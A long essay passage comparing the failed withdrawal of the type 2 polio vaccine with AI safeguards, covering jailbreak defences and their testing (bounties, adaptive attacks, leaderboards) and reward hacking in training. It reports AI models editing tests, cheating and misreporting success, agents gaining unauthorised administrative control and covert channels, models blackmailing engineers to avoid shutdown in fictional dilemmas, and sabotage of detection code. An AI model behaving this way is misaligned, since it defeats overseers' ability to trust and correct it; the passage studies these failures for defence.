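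To stop an outbreak, health workers had to bring back the live type 2 vaccine, which could start new outbreaks among unprotected people nearby. Molodecky and Sutter count 26 strains of vaccine-derived type 2 virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the eight years after the withdrawal. Vaccine used within the country started 22 of them. One strain that arose in Nigeria in 2020 paralysed more than 760 people in 15 countries.

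### Paralysis cases since 2016

The withdrawal seemed to work at first. In the first two years, only four countries had outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus. Pakistan and Syria stopped theirs quickly, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. The counts below come from Ling (2025), in *Polio Position 07 October 2025*, for 2016 to 2022 and from WHO (2026) for later years.

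| Year | People paralysed by vaccine-derived type 2 virus |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 |
| 2017 | 96 |
| 2018 | 71 |
| 2019 | 366 |
| 2020 | 1,079 |
| 2021 | 671 |
| 2022 | 687 |
| 2023 | 396 |
| 2024 | 448 |
| 2025 | 228 |
| 2026, to 4 August | 78 |

Insiders shared the early optimism. Roland Sutter, then at WHO, described the withdrawal as a major achievement in an article titled *Study shows "the switch" was a success*. He was also one of the two experts who later evaluated it and concluded that "the switch was a failure". GPEI commissioned their evaluation, and one of its partners, the CDC, paid for it. Those ties make the verdict more credible, because any bias from them would probably have favoured the programme.

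By the time of the evaluation, the virus had reached 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 of them. Molodecky and Sutter describe this as a tenfold increase in cases compared with the period before the withdrawal. GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion on outbreak response.

This comparison leaves out some paralysis that the withdrawal prevented. At the earlier rate of about 50 outbreak cases a year, there would have been about 400 in eight years, so the increase was about 2,900. If the type 2 vaccine had continued to paralyse 75 to 150 people a year directly, it would have caused another 600 to 1,200 cases over the same period. On these figures, there were still at least 1,700 more cases with the withdrawal than there would have been without it. The true difference is uncertain, because outbreaks might have become more common anyway as countries ran fewer preventive vaccination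 campaigns.

### What the evaluation blamed

Molodecky and Sutter think the main cause was the failure to stop outbreaks, especially in the first three years, when many children were still immune. In the fourth year, 42% of virus detections came from provinces left out of recent campaigns in the same country. Another 26% came from provinces where teams had already run two rounds of vaccination, which suggests that the teams had missed too many children. After 44% of detections, the next campaign did not start for more than three months. The evaluation also faults GPEI's leaders for failing to recognise how serious the problem had become.

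Success against wild polio, like success against malaria, had led people to cut back the work that produced it, and this weakened some of the teams. After Nigeria recorded its last wild case in 2016, it scaled back preventive campaigns and became less able to respond quickly. Pakistan, which still had wild type 1 polio, kept experienced teams and stopped vaccine-derived type 2 virus twice, although its second outbreak lasted about two years.

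Some of the danger was foreseeable. Before the withdrawal, unpublished models showed growing gaps in type 2 immunity, and several African countries ran extra vaccination campaigns in response. WHO's expert advisers had also set conditions for the withdrawal, including the absence of all persistent outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus for at least six months (WHO, 2015). But the virus was still spreading unnoticed when the withdrawal began. Six months without a known case is weak evidence that an outbreak has ended, because only one infection in 2,000 causes paralysis.

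An annex to the evaluation, published in draft by GPEI (2024), marks the requirement for an injected dose as "NOT MET". It marks the requirement to secure remaining type 2 virus the same way because large quantities of the old vaccine were still in storage. However, investigators could trace only one outbreak to leftover vaccine with certainty.

Wild type 2 polio was correctly certified as eradicated. A worker at a Dutch vaccine factory was accidentally infected with the wild virus in 2017, but it did not spread. The mistake was to infer that children could safely go without the live vaccine. That required health services to find the vaccine-derived virus still in circulation, protect children born after the withdrawal, and stop new outbreaks quickly, which many could not do. Countries could end smallpox vaccination more safely because vaccinia, the virus in the vaccine, cannot turn into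 smallpox, and doctors would probably have noticed any smallpox that remained.

### The newer vaccine and the latest counts

Scientists have redesigned the type 2 oral vaccine so that its weakened virus needs several genetic changes, instead of one or two, to regain much of its strength. Those changes rarely occur together, like the mutations needed to resist a combination of drugs, but the virus makes so many copies that some risk remains. Countries began using the new vaccine in March 2021, and it has since started some outbreaks.

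While some governments waited for the promised safer vaccine instead of using the old one, their outbreaks grew. Manufacturing delays then limited supplies of the new vaccine, including in early 2024, according to *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*. Supply should now improve, because WHO approved the Indian company Biological E as a full manufacturer in February 2026. GPEI (2026) expects the company to make 600 million doses a year.

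Type 2 cases are well below their peak, but it is not clear that they are still falling. WHO had counted 78 by 4 August 2026, compared with 228 for all of 2025, but reports often arrive months late. At the same point in 2025, WHO had counted 99 cases of all vaccine-derived types, of which at least 81 must have been type 2, since the other types caused only 18 cases in the whole year. Surveillance may also have weakened, because countries had reported 20% fewer cases of sudden limp paralysis from any cause, which health workers investigate for polio.

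*Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) gives a more hopeful figure, which apparently includes virus found in sewage as well as paralysed patients. In late November 2026, GPEI's *Polio this week* (2026) listed three new type 2 cases in South Sudan and virus in sewage from Kenya, Somalia and Uganda. Earlier that year, sewage tests found vaccine-derived type 2 virus in Britain and Australia, where nobody is known to have been paralysed.

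GPEI has moved its target for certifying the end of vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks to the end of 2029. It also plans to eventually withdraw the oral vaccine against types 1 and 3. Molodecky and Sutter recommend that GPEI first show it can stop outbreaks within six months. They also recommend that it define failure in advance and consider withdrawing the vaccine one region at a time. Type 1 virus paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, ten times the rate for type 2, so the same number of infections after a withdrawal would paralyse ten times as many children.

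## Jailbreaks: defences that passed their own tests

The planners who withdrew the type 2 polio vaccine relied on the absence of known outbreaks, although the virus was still spreading. People who build defences for AI systems have often relied on similar evidence, from tests in which no known attack worked. This happened first with image recognition. In 2013, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an AI system mislabel a photograph. Others soon published defences against such doctored images and reported that existing attacks failed. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed new attacks that defeated ten methods of detecting doctored images. The next year, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences accepted by a leading conference, and fully broke six and partly broke a seventh. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another 13, even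 though the inventors had tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence.

Inventors are badly placed to test their own defences. A careful inventor fixes every weakness they can think of before publishing, so any that remain are ones they missed.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published tests of 12 recent defences for language models, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

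One jailbreak defence failed 96% of the time against one adaptive attack and 98% against another. In an online contest, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against one prompt injection defence and 178 against another. They succeeded in every scenario they were given, whereas a static attack succeeded in none.

Three of the 12 defences consisted of extra instructions to the model. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without these instructions.

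These failures mostly reflect weak tests, not a change in the attackers. The researchers applied existing attack ideas with more care and computing power, so a determined tester could probably have found many of the same weaknesses when the defences first appeared.

The 90% figure has limits too. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was. Cryptographers use a similar standard, under which breaking a good code should take more computation than anyone can carry out. But a developer deciding whether to release a product also needs to know how long an attack takes. The researchers also tested each defence in isolation, while large companies usually combine several.

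### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a longer record, because the company has paid outsiders to attack several versions. They are filters that work alongside a language model to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main target is the *universal jailbreak*, one strategy that works on most or all harmful requests in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that these jailbreaks are the most dangerous kind. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions and usually cannot tell when one is wrong, so a trick that works once by luck is of limited use.

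To build the filters, Anthropic's staff first write a *constitution*, a list of rules about what the model may and may not help with. In chemistry, for example, the rules allow explanations of high-school lessons and household products but forbid help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and engineers train the filters on them. The permitted examples are essential because a filter trained only on harmful ones might block almost anything about chemistry.

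The input filter checks the user's request. The output filter checks the answer while the model is still writing it. After each word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the limit is 50% and the estimates run 2%, 5%, 30%, 70%, the filter stops the answer at the fourth step. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters.

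### The bounty programme and the public challenge

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task and are fairly confident that the figure was above 3,000. No participant got answers to all ten questions, even when the answers needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When the answers needed a similar level of detail to that model's, nobody got more than six.

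One reported jailbreak seemed to have succeeded, but Anthropic traced the result to a mistake its engineers had made when installing the filters. Researchers care whether a fault lies in the filters or in their installation, but a criminal could exploit either, so testers have to attack the whole product as well as its parts.

The prototype filters in this test were also far too strict for everyday use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version. Compared with the unguarded model, it raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with these filters and 14% without them. But the paid attackers had tested only the strict prototype, so their failure was weak evidence about the practical version.

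Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025, soon after the paper appeared. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to the company, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The bounty had taken a similar number of hours and produced no universal jailbreak. The results may differ because of changes to the filters, different participants or luck.

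Anthropic's original claim remained true as worded, because it covered only an early version and the people who had tested it. But a reader who took it to mean that universal jailbreaks were no longer possible would have been proved wrong within two weeks.

### The 2026 version

Anthropic kept rebuilding the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared an older version with three successors. Testers again tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to at least six of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

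| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.073% |
| First replacement | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Intermediate version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050% |

The first replacement evaluates each answer together with the request, whereas the older output filter checked only the answer. This improved security but required 50% more computation to run the filters. The intermediate version therefore screens all traffic with a small filter and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

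In the final version, a *probe* screens traffic first. It is a simple formula that checks the language model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. The computer has already calculated that activity, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. About 5.5% of traffic goes to a larger filter, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the larger filter tend to make different mistakes, so together they work better than either alone.

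The benefit of adding a second filter, like that of adding a second drug, depends on the two failing independently. If both filters miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that both miss, so a test with old attacks may overstate the protection.

The newer systems are probably better than the older one, but the table is not enough to rank them against each other. Together, the three newer systems had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. If all four were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap this large in favour of the newer ones less than 5% of the time. The evidence for the final version alone is weaker. If it were no better than the older system, there would still be about a 15% chance that it had no more than one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two. These calculations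 treat queries as independent, which they are not, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. The final version also refuses slightly more ordinary requests than the intermediate one, so some of its advantage might come from greater strictness.

The bounty on the intermediate version accurately measured what its participants could do, but other testers could do more. No participant found an attack that got answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

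Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers like these found one every 580 hours on average, there would still be a 5% chance that they would find none in that time. Fifteen people working full-time put in about 580 hours in a week, so the test cannot rule out that a team of that size and similar skill would find one in about a week on average. A more expert team might need less time.

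In February 2026, a month after the paper, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The price of strict filters

A developer can make a filter harder to beat by setting it to block more. A filter that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, but nobody could use the model. The early prototype refused 44% of ordinary requests, while the final 2026 version refused 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured the lower rate by running the filters on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting them block anyone.

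Even a filter this selective mostly blocks people who mean no harm. Suppose one request in a million comes from somebody who wants to build a weapon. If the filter refuses 500 requests in every million, at least 499 of those refusals affect other people. Many are probably students, doctors or scientists, whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones more than most people's do.

A company may decide not to run a filter on every request if it needs too much computing. The final version's filters need only 3.5% as much computing as the older ones. The new system also protects better and refuses fewer requests than the older one. Together these improvements are a substantial advance, even though the filters can still be broken.

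### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Companies usually test their safeguards using their own methods, which makes their results hard to compare. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 fixed jailbreaks against the leading models of four companies. Of these, 1,000 were chosen at random from a very large set, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biology or cyberattacks.

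| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs differ by more than a hundredfold. For Grok 4.5, the expert's choices were universal 77% of the time, compared with about 6% for the random ones, so an experienced attacker would have needed very few tries. In cyberattacks, the model's weakest field, the average cost was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

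A newer model is not always better protected than the one it replaces. Ten jailbreaks in the expert's set were universal in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3, and none of them were universal in biology for Grok 4.5. But in the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, likewise found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The effort the company had put into its defences mattered more.

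Timm and colleagues think other companies could greatly reduce the gap with methods their competitors already use and have described publicly. They attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a layered system that July.

### What "held" means when the budget is fixed

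FAR.AI announced that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had "held", but added that this is "not a certificate of safety". If none of 1,000 randomly chosen jailbreaks works, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the whole set would work. FAR.AI drew from a set of more than 100 million possible jailbreaks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

The cost estimate follows similar logic. As a simplified example, suppose each try costs $10 and 1,000 tries all fail. If one jailbreak in 333 worked, the chance of seeing no success would be only about 5%. An attacker who keeps choosing jailbreaks at random would therefore probably need to spend at least $3,330 on average. The $14,000 is a minimum of this kind, not the price of a successful attack, and the true cost could be much higher.

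But the estimate applies only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and method. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they plan to include in later versions, so an adaptive attack could cost more or less than $14,000. This was a static test, though much larger and more varied than most. It is strong evidence that two of the models had serious weaknesses and weaker evidence that the other two did not.

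The automated grader may also have missed some successes. When the researchers compared it with human reviewers on 600 responses from slightly older models, it rarely raised false alarms but missed 23.6% of the responses that the reviewers considered real jailbreaks. If such misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the grader to count it as working on 75%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more universal jailbreaks than they counted, but they do not think this affects the comparison between models, which seems reasonable given how large the gap is.

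The definition of "universal" also affects the result. Anthropic's January 2026 claim concerned attacks that got answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability in its final system yielded answers to at least six (75%), so it might have counted as universal by FAR.AI's standard. Two claims of "no universal jailbreak" are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

### The jailbreak that closed Fable 5

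A month before FAR.AI's test, a jailbreak had made Fable 5 unavailable. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026. It also offered trusted organisations a version called Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that on 12 June the US government banned non-US citizens from using either version, because the jailbreak gave access to the model's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

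Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocks the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. That is a good result, and stopping known techniques quickly is an important part of controlling jailbreaks. But AI Safety Newsletter's description of the jailbreak as "now addressed" is broader than this evidence supports. The result is weak evidence about the next technique, and an attacker can often try the known one many times.

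The episode also made companies look more closely at how much harm a jailbreak allows. A jailbroken model may answer a forbidden question badly. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test, and it got 74.2% of the questions right normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. A novice might not succeed with such unreliable instructions. But the loss of accuracy varies greatly between jailbreaks, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable. AISI found that its universal jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

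After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard test of a jailbreak's consequences, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the system to the scores that security experts give software flaws. The system grades a jailbreak by how much ability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

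Ratings like these would let a developer make a more precise claim than "solved". When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported in its *System Card* (2026) that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, rather than claiming that nobody could jailbreak the model. Such a claim is easier to test than a promise of perfect security, but its meaning depends on how the company defines "critical". Health agencies made "elimination" easier to achieve by redefining it, and AI companies could do the same with severity ratings if nobody else checked them.

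Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless requests, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model that is more capable in cybersecurity than earlier ones. They make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but are still more likely to block a request than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same model, and Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the safeguards are what allow it to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone.

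### How long it takes an expert to break a model

AISI has tested the safeguards of leading models in cooperation with the companies that make them. Its *Trends Report* states that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, but the time they needed varied widely. In one test of protection against biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and use a weakness that was already public. In a test of another leading model, released six months later, the work required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

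This comparison involves only two models, and AISI chose a field in which companies had worked especially hard. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's testing team, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. An average across all fields would therefore show much less progress than the best result.

Protection against cyberattacks may have improved since then. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Two months later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or its predecessor, GPT-5.5. These results are compatible because AISI's experts could adapt their attacks to the model, while FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks.

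A pessimist can point out that experts keep breaking these defences. Earlier tests missed weaknesses in image defences, in the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues studied, and in successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers. There is no good reason to expect the current systems to be different. In November 2026, AISI reported a related problem with *monitors*, systems that watch an AI model for misconduct. The choice of attacks in a test can make a monitor look more reliable than it is.

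An optimist can reply that security has never required an unbreakable defence. A bank does not need a perfect vault if opening it takes longer than the police need to arrive. On this view, the important result is that breaking the best-protected models now takes hours of expert work, when a publicly known trick used to be enough. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has spent a decade studying how to make AI systems resist attacks. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with him, says he was fairly pessimistic until recently about defences against people who want to use AI to cause as much harm as possible.

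Both readings fit the evidence, but the optimistic one depends on who is attacking. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for an impulsive or unskilled person, but a government or a well-funded criminal group can easily manage it. An attacker can also turn to a less protected model, such as an *open-weight* model, whose files anyone can download and alter.

Finding a jailbreak also takes far more work than reusing it. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the work comes to about 25 seconds per user, and automated attacks could reduce it further. Few of those people will get to use the jailbreak if the developer finds and blocks it within an hour. But the seven hours will have provided little protection if the jailbreak goes unnoticed for six months. A developer that reports how long testers needed to break a model should therefore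 also report how long it takes to detect and block a new jailbreak.

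## Reward hacking: when the training process finds the gap

The training process itself finds reward hacks, whereas a jailbreak needs someone who keeps trying to get forbidden help. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. This also reinforces any trick that scores well without accomplishing the task. The score exerts selection pressure on the model's behaviour, much as a drug does on bacteria.

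*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several early cases. One AI system was supposed to complete a boat race but drove in circles collecting power-ups. Another was supposed to grab a ball with a digital claw but learned to hold the claw in front of the ball, which fooled the person judging it. A third, trained to spot pneumonia in chest scans, learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

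Developers cannot always predict which behaviour a scoring system will reward. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI had wanted to give the chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and its scoring system gave higher marks to answers that mentioned such creatures. The company then trained newer models partly on those answers, which strengthened the tendency.

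### How blocking one cheat favours another

Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. At first, the model programs honestly in 98.9% of its attempts, and 40% of those pass. In 1% of attempts it edits the tests, which always works. In the remaining 0.1% it writes a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers, which works 80% of the time. In a simple model of training, each round changes the share of each strategy according to how well it scores:

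new share = old share × pass rate of the strategy / average pass rate

After five rounds, the developer notices the edited tests and locks the files, so that editing them scores nothing from then on.

| Round | Honest programming | Editing the tests | Recognising the inputs | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 5, before the lock | 49.5% | 48.9% | 1.6% | 70% |
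| 6 | 93.9% | 0% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 10 | 49.1% | 0% | 50.9% | 60% |
| 15 | 2.9% | 0% | 97.1% | 79% |

In round 6, the developer can truthfully report that cheating has fallen by 88%. Four rounds later, cheating is back to its earlier level. Without the lock, the second cheat would never have reached 2% of attempts, because editing the tests earned more reward. Once the lock blocked test editing, the second cheat became the easiest way to score. The pass rate ends up nearly twice as high as at the start, although the model is no better at programming.

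To stop the second cheat from becoming more common, the developer has to make it pass less often than honest programs do. If reviewers catch half of the programs that recognise the inputs, that cheat's pass rate falls to 40%, the same as for honest programs, so they need to catch more than half. On harder tasks, where only 10% of honest programs pass, they would have to catch more than seven in eight. This may help explain researcher Kunvar Thaman's finding, cited by Rogero, that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions.

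In real training, a model that becomes better at programming has less to gain from cheating. But a capable model can also work out a new cheat by reasoning about the test, so the cheat need not exist beforehand as a rare habit.

Developers have watched real models move from one cheat to another. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trains coding *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. When the team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around this. In a more serious case at OpenAI, models exploited an internal system for over two months, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrative control. The company found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It removed the agents' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, according to Rogero, the agents had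 found a new way to communicate through the same system.

### Lower cheating rates and what they measured

Developers seldom claim to have ended reward hacking, but they do report reducing it. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it announced that they were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to this behavior. Readers can't tell from a relative figure alone how often a model still cheats. If the older model cheated half the time, the new ones would cheat about 18% of the time, but if it cheated 5% of the time, they would cheat less than 2% of the time.

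Later tests of newer models found frequent cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a programming test called MirrorCode. In June, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. These results don't refute the 2025 claim, which concerned other models and tasks, but they show that it would be wrong to infer from it that Claude models had largely stopped cheating.

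Telling a model not to cheat is the easiest fix, but it may do little. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, both with the ordinary instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. When asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95%. The higher rate could easily be chance if METR made only a few attempts with each prompt, but the results show no sign of a large benefit from either request.

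Rogero's survey includes conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more, even though Rogero's employer wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. One group of researchers found that more capable models cheated less overall, while Cursor found that they generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. A third study also found more cheating in more capable models, except for Claude. With such varied results, no one can assume that the problem will disappear as models improve or that it will always get worse.

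Cheating also happens outside tests. The research organisation Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and rated the behaviour in nearly 2% of sessions as severe.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that a model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals and to cooperate with imagined bad actors. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting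 reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers set out to produce a model that cheated, so their experiment cannot show how often ordinary training has this effect. After they gave the model a standard form of safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, it behaved well in casual conversation but still misbehaved in more complex tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

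Another fix, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that this works because the model has learned from human writing that cheats tend to be bad in other ways, and permission stops it from linking cheating with other bad behaviour. Strictly prohibiting cheating had the opposite effect, perhaps because a model rewarded for cheating after a clear ban also learns to disobey. Inoculation mainly limits the wider misbehaviour, and the model still cheats in training. Later research found gaps in that protection, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommended it only as one of several safeguards.

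Punishing visible signs of cheating can remove the signs without stopping the cheating, just as using HRP2 tests to diagnose malaria can favour parasites that the tests cannot detect.

### Fixes that carry over and fixes that do not

A developer can also train a model on cases that resemble the test it failed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this with a different kind of misbehaviour. In fictional dilemmas, some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and others had sabotaged research or framed people for crimes. The researchers had Claude generate thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing wrong. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

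Adding ethical reasons for behaving well to the example responses reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the test results alone made the problem look closer to solved than it was. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

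Anthropic had already released a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it trained partly in this way. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, in situations far from its training.

For Opus 4.5 and later models, Anthropic used broader material. In one set of training conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Sonnet 4 improved about as much from these conversations as from the best set of test-like dilemmas, which contained 28 times as much text. It also did better on a broad automated assessment. In another experiment, blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants the model to think and act. The benefit of the documents persisted through further training with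 rewards, which could easily have undone it.

This is good evidence that some fixes carry over to new situations. The model was trained to give advice, but the test required it to act, so it could not have succeeded just by memorising the right response to a familiar situation. However, most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models, and Anthropic judged its own work with its own tests.

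The evidence is weaker for reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage cheating. Opus 4.6 had received the broader training but still tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on METR's programming test, so good behaviour in ethical dilemmas evidently did not prevent cheating there.

Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, about an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which one kind of training carried over and another did not. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models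 at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who rely on reading that reasoning may therefore miss more of what a model is doing.

### AI researchers that reduced ten failures

If broad training works better than narrow training, someone has to find the right broad training for each failure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) showed that AI agents can do part of this work. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking. The agents proposed training methods and tried them on small open-weight models, with about half an hour of training per attempt.

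The scoring made it difficult to succeed with a narrow fix. For each failure, the agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once. The score for one test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 40% to 70% therefore closes half of the gap. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero.

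For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to larger models and, in almost all cases, to audits in which another AI system invented new situations. But when agents improved their methods against only one test, the results did not carry over. This matches what Kutasov and colleagues found, with a different set of failures and much smaller models.

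The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers had made proposals. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning score was also the highest of about 150, so it was probably partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

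Some of the agents exploited this. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. An agent whose job was to reduce reward hacking could still cheat on the measure of its own success, so people need to check automated research as carefully as they check the models it produces.

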